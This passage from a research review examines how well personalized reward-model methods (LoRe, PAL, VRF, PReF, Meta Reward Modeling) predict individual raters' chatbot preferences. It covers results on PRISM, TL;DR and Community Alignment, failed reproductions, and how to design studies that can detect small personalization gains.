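- The frozen reward model already predicted 76.1% of choices before any training on this data. Qwen's own probabilities for the responses predicted 58.9%.
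- Bose and colleagues tested each rater on 1,000 prompts that they had kept out of training. Lee and colleagues used nine test comparisons per unseen rater.
- Bose and colleagues averaged 20 runs and Lee and colleagues averaged five.

The last two differences affect precision more than the average. With 1,000 unseen raters, nine comparisons each still make 9,000.

The choice of prompts could matter more. Lee and colleagues describe a pool of 9,402 prompts, the same number as in the first study's training set alone. If their test comparisons came from that pool, the 45,000 training comparisons would have covered each prompt almost five times on average. The network would then have been trained on many of the test responses, along with other raters' choices between them. That would help every method, including the baseline.

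The network is the most likely explanation. With frozen embeddings, the baseline can learn only one direction in the embedding space, while LoRe can learn several and combine them. Training all layers makes the baseline much more flexible, so it can better learn what the ten reward models have in common, and its accuracy rises by four points. Xu and colleagues also used frozen embeddings with 4,096 numbers, and LoRe again beat the baseline, by five points, which fits this explanation.

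LoRe itself got worse, which a stronger baseline doesn't explain. LoRe can always copy the baseline by making all its components the same, so its lower score must come from training, which evidently found poor components in this setup. Estimating weights from nine answers isn't the problem, because LoRe did almost as badly on seen raters (89.4%) as on unseen ones (88.6%). VRF reached 95.1% on unseen raters with the same network and the same constraint on its weights.

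PReF had the opposite problem, scoring 94.4% on seen raters but 81.1% on unseen ones. The unseen raters are near copies of the seen ones, so components that work for one group should work for the other. The drop in accuracy must therefore come mainly from fitting a new rater's weights to nine answers. This may happen because the penalty is too weak, as discussed earlier.

Another reason for caution about LoRe's published numbers is that Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce its accuracies on real raters. Citing correspondence with LoRe's developers, they report that a preprocessing bug had affected the published figures. It is unclear whether the bug also affected the PersonalLLM results.

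The size of any gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the baseline. At α = 0.1, the baseline scored 93.1% in one test with frozen embeddings and 89.0% in the other, where it also varied by almost four points between runs. Xu and colleagues had a bigger problem in a test using HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of response quality, with raters who weighted those ratings differently. Their trained baseline scored 63.2% on unseen raters, below the pretrained reward model's 67.4%. LoRe scored 70.1%, which is 6.9 points above the trained baseline but only 2.7 above the pretrained model, the fairer comparison.

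### When the raters fit the model

The simulations show that when raters differ along shared components, ten or so answers can be enough to predict a new rater clearly better than any single reward model could. The 13-feature raters are the best evidence, because their baseline is close to its theoretical limit and the model had to learn the components itself. Eldagla and colleagues found the same with tastes they had built into the data, where each rater's own reward direction predicted 91% of choices and one shared direction predicted only 52%.

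Simulations are also good at exposing faulty estimators. If a method can't recover tastes that fit its assumptions, as PReF couldn't with nine answers on PersonalLLM, there is little reason to trust its estimates for Chloe.

Simulations can't be used to measure how much Chloe differs from everyone else, because the researcher sets that difference. In the simplified calculation for the 13 features, the best non-personalized model scores 50% if raters like each feature with probability 0.5, 63% if the probability is 0.7, and 80% if it is 0.9. The room for improvement shrinks from 50 points to 20 even though the methods are the same, and we can't learn from a simulation which probability best describes real people.

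## How well do the methods predict real people?

Only real choices can show how much Chloe differs from everyone else. For text, researchers have mostly taken those choices from two public datasets with nearly opposite strengths.

### Many people with few answers, or few people with many

PRISM covers many people who each gave a few answers. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. They mostly didn't choose between pairs, so researchers have to build comparisons from the scores. Lee and colleagues, for example, pair the response a person scored highest with the one they scored lowest. The person's preference in such a pair should be easier to predict than their preference between two responses picked at random.

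Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both dropped everyone with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287 people. Half of these people are seen raters and half are unseen, and half of each person's data is reserved for testing. An unseen rater supplies about four comparisons for adaptation in the LoRe experiments and nearly ten in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, who used a demographically balanced subset of 1,246 people.

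The TL;DR dataset consists of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a record of which worker preferred which. After researchers remove workers with fewer than 50 labels, only 40 remain, but they have about 3,750 labels each on average, by the count of Cai and colleagues. Half of each worker's labels are for testing. To imitate scarce data, training uses only 100 or 150 comparisons from each of the 20 seen workers, and adaptation uses 50 from each of the 20 unseen workers.

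TL;DR is a favorable test of personalization in that fifty answers are more than Chloe would give. It is much less favorable in that the components have to come from just 20 people. In the earlier calculation of how to divide 2,000 labels among raters, 20 raters with 100 labels each gave by far the worst bound.

### The LoRe result and the reruns

In April 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of unseen raters' choices on PRISM, against 61.0% for the non-personalized baseline. A ten-point gain is large for only four answers. Barreto and colleagues needed ten answers to gain eight points, even with simulated raters who never made a mistake. If the LoRe figure were right, it would be the best evidence that a few answers are enough to personalize a reward model for real people.

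Cai and colleagues reran the comparison in January 2026 in a very similar setup, with the same filter, embeddings from a pretrained reward model, and 20 random splits into seen and unseen raters. LoRe scored 63.1% and the baseline 64.2%. Lee and colleagues, with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, got 59.7% for LoRe and 60.2% for the baseline. The table gives accuracy on unseen PRISM raters, in percent:

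| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.3 | 59.5 | 54.9 |
| Non-personalized baseline | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 59.7 |
| Group Preference Optimization | – | 64.2 | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9 | – |
| VRF | – | – | 61.6 |

The baseline's accuracy differs by four points between the two reruns, but LoRe scores slightly below it in both. Chance can't explain the difference from the original result, because LoRe's accuracy varied by only about a point between runs in all three experiments.

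Eldagla and colleagues later attributed LoRe's high accuracy to a formatting error in its public code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the network wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred response almost every time by avoiding brackets, even on test data. When they fixed the formatting, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

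Citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, Eldagla and colleagues link thePREPROCESSING bug mentioned earlier to LoRe's published accuracies. They don't cite a public correction, so their account of what the developers said is secondhand, but other researchers can check the code for the formatting error itself.

The explanation is also incomplete. A bug that allows 98% accuracy should have produced a published figure near 98%, not 71%. The baseline is LoRe with one component, trained on the same embeddings, so it should also have learned to avoid brackets, but it scored 61%. Eldagla and colleagues don't explain either discrepancy. The released code may differ from the code used to produce the published table.

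The problems in the original table may not be limited to LoRe. PAL scored 70.8% on seen raters there, but 61.7% when Cai and colleagues reran it. The released code also mistakenly read the pretrained model's reward from an internal layer instead of the part of the network that produces the score. That might be why the pretrained model scored about two points lower in the original table than in the rerun, even though it needs no training on PRISM.

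LoRe's 71% result on PRISM is best set aside, whether or not the bug explains it, because two groups that built their experiments separately both found no gain from LoRe on that dataset.

### How much do the newer methods add on PRISM?

Meta Reward Modeling beats the baseline by 0.7 points, 64.9% to 64.2%. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% using embeddings from a newer release of the pretrained reward model, but they trained no baseline on those embeddings. Before any training on PRISM, the newer release is 0.6 points more accurate than the older one, so the extra 0.3 points may come entirely from the newer release, not from personalization.

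The choice of embeddings matters for the paper's main claim. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with newer embeddings as significantly better than the best competing method, and the 1.1% improvement they quote for unseen raters compares new embeddings with old ones. On the old embeddings, the closest competitor is SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of the rater from their past choices and uses it to judge new pairs. SynthesizeMe scored 64.5%, but they tested it on only a quarter of the comparisons because it is slow.

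VRF's margin is twice as large, 61.6% against 60.2%, but its baseline is weaker. Raj trained a non-personalized reward model with 7 billion parameters on PRISM, and it predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 people who were not in the training data. A matching model with half a billion parameters did about three points worse. These two results are close to the baselines in the two reruns, so the baselines look sound, and network size seems to explain most of the gap between them. Using the larger network therefore improves predictions for new people by more than either personalization method does.

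It is unclear whether VRF would keep its advantage with a larger network, because Lee and colleagues give no baseline for the larger networks they tried. With networks of up to 8 billion parameters and a lightweight form of fine-tuning, VRF's accuracy on unseen raters rose only from 60.6% to 61.2%. Raj's non-personalized model of similar size reached 64.0%, but it was trained on nearly four times as many comparisons.

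VRF's 1.4-point gain over the baseline may not come mainly from learning each person's taste, because VRF also uses a special loss that tempers predictions when the components disagree. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, VRF scored 58.1%, two points below the baseline. The baseline has no comparable protection against the overconfidence we saw earlier, and the experiments don't test whether adding some would close the gap.

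The other reason is that VRF needs little information about the rater. Its lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest, at 1.9 points, when new raters supplied a single comparison. One comparison reveals little about a rater, so a lead that appears this early probably comes mostly from a better model of what people in general like. New raters benefit from that improvement, but it isn't personalization in the sense of Chloe and Ben getting different scores.

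It is also unclear how much of Meta Reward Modeling's gain comes from personalization, because its single adaptation step seems to change the weights very little. Even if personalization accounts for the whole gain in both cases, the gains are small. A 0.7-point gain means one more correct prediction in about 140 comparisons, and a 1.4-point gain one more in about 70.

On PRISM, too, the methods predict new raters about as well as the raters they were trained on, so being new isn't the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues report that LoRe scored 63.0% on seen raters and 63.1% on unseen ones, and Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.8% and 64.9%. If the components captured individual taste well but failed to transfer to new people, scores should have been higher for seen raters. Personalization therefore barely helps even the people whose choices trained the model.

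### Somewhat larger gains on TL;DR

The next table gives accuracy on the 20 unseen TL;DR workers when each seen worker contributes 150 comparisons, in percent:

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.3 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Non-personalized baseline | 64.3 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| VPL | 62.7 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| PAL | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
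| LoRe | 66.7 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 69.5 | – |
| VRF | – | – | 62.4 |

Here LoRe beats the baseline in all three experiments, and also with 100 comparisons per seen worker. Its margin in the two reruns is 0.6 to 2.0 points. Meta Reward Modeling gains 1.3 points over the same baseline (1.2 with 100 comparisons), and VRF gains 2.0. These differences are still small, but they all favor the methods over the baseline, which is not the case on PRISM.

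The original LoRe experiments also show a margin of 6.2 points over the baseline, with 100 comparisons per seen worker. Most of that margin seems to come from a weak baseline. The baseline scored 60.0%, less than the 62.6% that Cai and colleagues got from a pretrained model with no training on summaries. Adding 50 comparisons per worker then raised the baseline by 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.4 points in the reruns.

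Cai and colleagues plausibly attribute the better results on TL;DR to richer feedback from each person, since 50 answers should give a much better estimate of a rater's weights than four or ten. Their results do not support their claim that methods which feed a rater's past choices into a shared network achieve clear gains on TL;DR. VPL scores slightly below the baseline, and Group Preference Optimization scores at most 0.4 points above it, with a standard deviation of about one point.

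It is unclear how far the TL;DR gains would generalize. Each experiment averages over several random splits, but the splits all reshuffle the same 40 workers, and a few workers with strong and consistent tastes could produce a one-point average gain. Checking this would require the gain for each worker. TL;DR has enough labels to measure it, with over a thousand test comparisons per worker, but the published tables give only averages and the spread between runs.

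Pretraining matters far more than personalization on this dataset too. Lee and colleagues' network had seen no preference data before, and it learned from only 2,000 or 3,000 labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models began to do noticeably better than chance at around that number. The baseline that started from a pretrained reward model was about eight points more accurate.

### PAL's claim about unseen raters

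Chen and colleagues claim in PAL's abstract that on TL;DR their method is 1.7% more accurate than the previous best for seen raters and 36% more accurate for unseen ones. No gain close to 36% appears in the later experiments. With 100 comparisons per seen worker, Bose and colleagues found PAL 4.9 points above the non-personalized baseline. In their other five tests, PAL ranged from 1.9 points below the baseline to 0.2 points above it.

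Percentage improvements can mislead here. If the previous best method had scored 60%, a 36% relative improvement would put PAL at about 82%, but no method in the three experiments reaches 70% on these workers.

The results probably differ because the data do. The reruns use the workers' own choices. For summaries, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the relabeled comparisons described earlier, which have a planted taste for longer or shorter summaries. If the 36% comes from those comparisons, it measures how well PAL recovers the planted taste and should be grouped with the simulation results.

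### When people judge the responses

A company ultimately wants to know whether Chloe likes what the chatbot writes for her, not just whether a method can predict her old choices. Two groups have asked people directly whether they like what a chatbot writes for them.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to fit their weights, and then 15 more between a personalized response and GPT-4o's ordinary one. Across the group, volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%.

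That interval is ±10 points, but it would be about ±4.5 if the 420 comparisons were independent. If the interval treats each volunteer as one observation, the volunteers' win rates had a standard deviation of about 27 points, whereas chance alone would produce only 12 over 15 comparisons each. In that case, some volunteers must have liked the personalized responses much more than others did. If the win rates were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the volunteers would have preferred GPT-4o's ordinary responses overall.

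Singh and colleagues ran a controlled study with real people to test FSPO, which puts a rater's past choices into the prompt. On open-ended questions, its responses won 70% of comparisons against those of unpersonalized models. FSPO had learned from more than a million preferences of invented personas, so it is encouraging that it worked on real people. The win rate was lower than the 87% average with simulated users, as we would expect, since real people are less consistent than the personas.

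FSPO also has an easier kind of preference to infer. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a person prefers a quiet birthday with friends to one at a club, and FSPO suggests photography when they ask for a new hobby. A choice like the birthday one reveals a lot about someone. PRISM participants mostly scored chatbot answers to their own questions, and those answers may not have differed in such personal ways.

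### Would the responses have won anyway?

Both studies compare a personalized response with an ordinary one, and the personalized response can win for reasons unrelated to the person. If most people find GPT-4o's answers a little too long, a system that had learned this from its seen raters would shorten the answers for everyone, and it could win two-thirds of the comparisons while treating all 28 volunteers the same.

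Even after GPT-4o's extensive tuning to please the average person, there may have been room for improvements that all 28 volunteers would like, because they may have shared tastes that differed from those of the people whose preferences shaped the model. The concern that improvements appeal to everyone, rather than to one person, is greater with FSPO, because fine-tuning on a million preferences changes how the model writes for everyone. The ordinary responses of current models may also be harder to beat than GPT-4o's.

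Most of the improvement over a pretrained reward model can come from training one model for everybody rather than from personalization. In the PRISM experiments of Cai and colleagues, the pretrained reward model has an accuracy of 59.5%, the non-personalized baseline 64.2% and Meta Reward Modeling 64.9%. Training one model for everybody therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 5.4 points that Meta Reward Modeling gains over the pretrained model. On TL;DR, it accounts for 5.6 of 6.9 points.

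These proportions don't carry over directly to the human studies. The pairs in PRISM differ only in the ways the chatbots' answers happened to differ, whereas a system that writes new responses can tailor them much more closely to a person's predicted tastes. A small gain in accuracy on recorded pairs could therefore accompany a large gain in how much people like the responses. The 67% and the 70% may mostly reflect individual preferences, but we can't tell from these study designs.

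Lee and colleagues used a stronger baseline, but a model judged the responses. For each prompt from an unseen PRISM participant, GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses, and VRF and the other methods each picked one. GPT-5.1, which could see the participant's profile, then compared each pick with the baseline's pick. Beating this baseline is more meaningful than beating an untuned model because the baseline also reflects what people in general like. VRF won most often. However, the eight responses followed styles named after VRF's own components, which may have favored it. The size of its advantage is also unclear because Lee and colleagues report win rates only relative to the lowest one.

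A human study could settle the question by also including responses written to suit the population weights and responses written to suit a different volunteer's weights. If Chloe likes responses written for Ben as much as those written for her, her 15 answers did not help tailor the responses to her.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose personal weights raise the win rate by 5 points over population weights, and people vary as much as PReF's volunteers apparently did. The study would need about 230 volunteers, each making 15 comparisons, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 28 volunteers, the difference would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected.

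## When individual weights add little, is the cause the raters, the data or the estimator?

On recorded choices by real people, individual weights improve accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or they may differ in ways that the data don't show or the estimators can't find. If Chloe's tastes are ordinary, there is no reason to ask her anything, but if the data are the problem, better questions could still help.

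### Removing the personal part

The most direct evidence comes from Eldagla and colleagues, whose method, Reward Basis Decomposition, gives each rater the population weights plus a personal deviation. After fitting both, they set every deviation to zero and predict the same held-out comparisons again. Any accuracy this loses must have come from the deviations.

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains choices by 3,603 people from five countries, who repeatedly picked the best of four responses. The test used 200 of the people who had judged English responses, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Each pick yields three comparisons, so 225 comparisons correspond to about 75 picks.

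Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The population weights accounted for the whole 3-point gain over the pretrained reward model.

Too strong a penalty could have suppressed the deviations, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The deviations didn't help at any of them. They also didn't help the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. (Training stops when the validation loss stops improving, which could keep the deviations small even without a penalty.)

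They also froze the components and the population weights and fitted deviations for 60 unseen raters:

| Adaptation comparisons | Population weights | With deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, so the losses could be due to chance. But adaptation never beat the population weights, even after 50 comparisons.

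Severe overfitting doesn't explain this. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 72.5% in training and 67% in testing, although LoRe overfit badly on the same data.

### Could the estimator find a taste if there were one?

Eldagla and colleagues gave 60 simulated raters known preferences and tried to recover them. A simulated rater's own reward direction predicted that rater's held-out choices about 40 points better than a randomly chosen other rater's direction did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

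The second test used PRISM's real embeddings, with 15 comparisons per person. The researchers split the raters into two groups and added opposite preferences along one embedding direction, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. A person's own direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single direction shared by everyone. Without the added preferences, personal directions scored 54%, three points below the shared one, so fitting them to 15 comparisons slightly lowers accuracy when there are no individual differences to find.

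These tests rule out a broken estimator and show that 15 comparisons per person are enough to find a strong preference, but they don't show how weak a preference the method could detect. The added preference was half as long as a typical difference between two embeddings. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the part of a difference that lies along a random direction is normally about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. The added preference was therefore about 32 times as large as the ordinary variation along such a direction, and the only other strength tested was eight times larger. Repeating the test with progressively weaker preferences would show where recovery fails.

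Both tests also used a preference planted directly in the embeddings. If the embeddings had lost information about some real taste, or if Chloe liked formality in letters but not in recipes, neither test would reveal the problem. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could remain.

### Do people want the same things?

On some tasks, people agree a lot. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the five people who labeled the most TL;DR summaries. The majority vote matched each person's choices 81–87% of the time. They take this as a sign that personalization has limited potential on this dataset.

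That range overstates how much the five raters agree, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If each rater flipped a coin for every pair, they would still match the majority 69% of the time. Even so, reward models predict only 60–70% of choices on TL;DR, so a better shared model could probably improve predictions a lot without individual weights.

Elsewhere people disagree more. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found clear disagreement about which response was better on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. In *HREF* (2024), annotators agreed 67% of the time with the others who had judged the same pair.

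Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in all. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People within each country varied widely in the values they preferred. Some of that variation must be chance, because each person made only about seven choices on each of the two main dimensions. If people picked at random among the three selected responses, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

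Disagreement between people is necessary for personalization but not sufficient. If Ana and Ben disagree because one of them was distracted, there is no difference in taste to learn.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Asking raters the same question twice helps separate their preferences from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure is uncertain by at least 10 points either way. It may also be somewhat low, because switching to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice.

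If people do repeat 68% of their choices, a perfect model of each person would predict between 68% and 80% of choices correctly. The upper limit applies if people pick the response they truly prefer 80% of the time on every pair, because they would then repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The lower limit applies if they are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would again repeat 68% of their choices (36% plus half of 64%), and a perfect model would predict the same share.

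Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between such a ceiling and the accuracy of a non-personalized model. The best non-personalized models score about 64% on PRISM, so the room there could be 4 to 16 points if PRISM's raters are as inconsistent as those in the retest. That is a big assumption, since the retest used different people and responses.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM in which a participant scored nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They argue that many such labels don't express a preference at all. However, most PRISM comparisons in the experiments come from scores for different responses to one prompt, and a 15-point shift often wouldn't change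 which response scored higher.

People can be consistent when the question is easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But judging similarity doesn't require a preference, and one point is a generous margin on such a short scale.

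Random errors in the labels make the gain from individual weights look smaller but don't remove it. If 20% of labels are randomly wrong, a 10-point gain in predicting what people truly prefer appears as a 6-point gain in predicting their labels. These errors also average out as someone answers more questions, so they better explain a small gain after Chloe's first five answers than a small gain for people with over 200 comparisons.

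### Did the responses differ enough?

If all the responses are polite, nobody's choices can reveal how much they value politeness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRISM has this problem. They had a language model relabel its comparisons, always choosing the response closer to one value, such as tradition, and then trained chatbots on those labels. Even with such consistent labels, the chatbots moved little toward that value.

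They then replaced PRISM's responses with four that one language model wrote together, under instructions to make them represent diverse values. Chatbots fine-tuned on these expressed the chosen value better than the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, up from close to 50% with the PRISM responses. PRISM's responses were evidently too similar for chatbots to learn even a strong and consistent preference of this kind.

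This is a good explanation for the small gains on PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment. There, Zhang and colleagues sought variety by using the same technique to generate three of the four responses in the first turn of every conversation, but the fitted deviations still added nothing. The responses may not have differed in the right ways, since people also care about qualities such as length and humor.

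PReF chooses its questions to reveal a particular rater's weights, but the pairs in the two public datasets weren't chosen this way, so 15 of PReF's questions could be considerably more informative than 15 of these comparisons.

### Do the embeddings keep individual tastes?

Eldagla and colleagues used frozen embeddings from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Such training does little to preserve features on which people disagree, as the simulations by Barreto and colleagues suggested.

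*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) provides indirect support. It uses a personalized reward model to pick the best of several candidate texts. With the network adapted to users, the method achieved 49% of the improvement that perfect picks would bring, compared with 17% with the network frozen. A version that used only the last token's embedding, as Eldagla and colleagues did, got worse as the number of candidates grew. The paper measured word overlap with a reference text, so the result may not carry over to choices between chatbot responses.

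Freezing the network can't be the whole explanation, because LoRe still did slightly worse than the non-personalized baseline on PRISM when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every layer. Their network was small, so a larger one might keep more of the differences between raters, but we don't have that comparison.

### Too few people, and too few shared questions

The components may also be poor. With eight components and 4,096 embedding values, Reward Basis Decomposition has to learn about 33,000 numbers. It trains on 60% of the roughly 45,000 comparisons in its Community Alignment sample, or about 27,000, which come from only about 9,000 separate choices. The population weights can do well if the network learns one good direction, but the individual deviations help only if it also learns the directions on which people differ, which are harder to find. Using all 941 eligible people would make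 this explanation easier to test.

In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. If Ana judged letters and Ben judged recipes, a difference between their choices could come from their tastes or from the topics. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that several people judge each prompt.

Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which is enough for a test that needs no embeddings or reward model. Researchers could divide these prompts in half and find pairs of people who agree unusually often on the first half. If those pairs also agree unusually often on the second half, stable differences in taste exist, and the embeddings or the estimator must be failing to capture them. If they don't, the raters or the responses are the more likely cause.

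### How many test comparisons does a one-point gain need?

Small gains are easy to miss and easy to find by accident. Suppose we test two models on the same N comparisons, and they make different predictions on a share q of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/N). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain g at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be 2.8 standard errors, so

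N ≈ 7.85 × q / g²

| Share of predictions that differ (q) | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 |

These numbers assume independent comparisons, but a model that suits Chloe on one pair is more likely to suit her on the next. If each person supplies 45 test comparisons with a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + 44 × 0.02 = 1.88. For q = 10%, detecting one point then takes about 14,700 comparisons.

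The Community Alignment test had 9,010 comparisons from 200 people, or about 45 each, so it could have missed a one-point gain if the deviations changed a tenth of the predictions. If they changed far fewer, the test was more sensitive, but the deviations could also help less. With 60 unseen raters and 45 comparisons each, a test could reliably detect only gains above about 2.3 points. Eldagla and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence against a large gain for new raters, but only weak evidence against a one-point gain.

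Accuracy also varies between training runs. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained the same model twice with the same random seed, and its accuracy changed from 74.5% to 73.5%. A one-point difference between two separately trained models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the difference persists over several runs.

### The case for small gains

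Researchers who do report gains blame the earlier estimators. Lee and colleagues argue that fitting each person's weights separately fails to use what people have in common. Their method, VRF, beat the baseline by 1.4 points on unseen PRISM raters, which is probably more than luck. The two scores had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9 points over five runs, so the lead is about three standard errors if the runs were independent.

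Every method also used the same network and was tested with one to nine answers per person, which makes the comparison fairer than most. VRF was the most accurate throughout. But the main experiments don't include a test with another person's answers swapped in, so the gain could come from something other than fitting each person's preferences.

The same doubt applies to Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average improvement of 2.8% over the best earlier method on data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its reward model also writes out its judgments, so comparing it with earlier personalized models can't isolate how much knowing the person helps.

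All of this is consistent with what Eldagla and colleagues report. A method can beat an ordinary baseline by learning more accurately what most people like, as their population weights did.

### Checks that separate personal gains from shared ones

Replacing a person's data with someone else's can overstate how much a model relies on individual differences. Romanova and colleagues studied a model that predicts the category of a news article from articles in the user's history. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points with a random other user's history, but most of that drop came from a change of topic. It fell by only 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and by 0.9 with an artificial history made of other people's articles, matched on category and content. For users absent from training, accuracy was 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's, with a 95% interval from −1.1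 to 2.2.

The measured benefit of the history also depended on the baseline. Hiding the history from the model trained with it lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original. The first comparison exaggerates the benefit because that model had learned to rely on a history.

For reward weights, the cleanest swap would give Chloe and Ana the same questions and then predict Chloe's later choices from Ana's answers. Only their choices would differ, so the topic couldn't affect the result. (A mismatch in topics can't explain why swapping directions made no difference on PRISM and Community Alignment, because it would have made people's own directions look better.)

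A convincing study needs at least these four comparisons:

| Comparison | If the gain is shared | If the gain is personal |
|---|---|---|
| Population weights, trained and tuned as carefully as the personalized model | They do equally well | They do worse |
| Weights from another person who answered the same or similar questions | They do equally well | They do worse |
| Accuracy after 0, 1, 5, 10 and more answers | Most of the gain is there at the start | The gain grows with the answers |
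| Personalized and population models on identical embeddings | The gain can disappear | The gain remains |

The study should also calculate error bars by resampling whole people, not single comparisons. Repeating a few of each person's questions some days later would show how much of their behavior any model could predict. With 200 people and five repeated questions each, the share of answers that stay the same would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if people vary widely in consistency.
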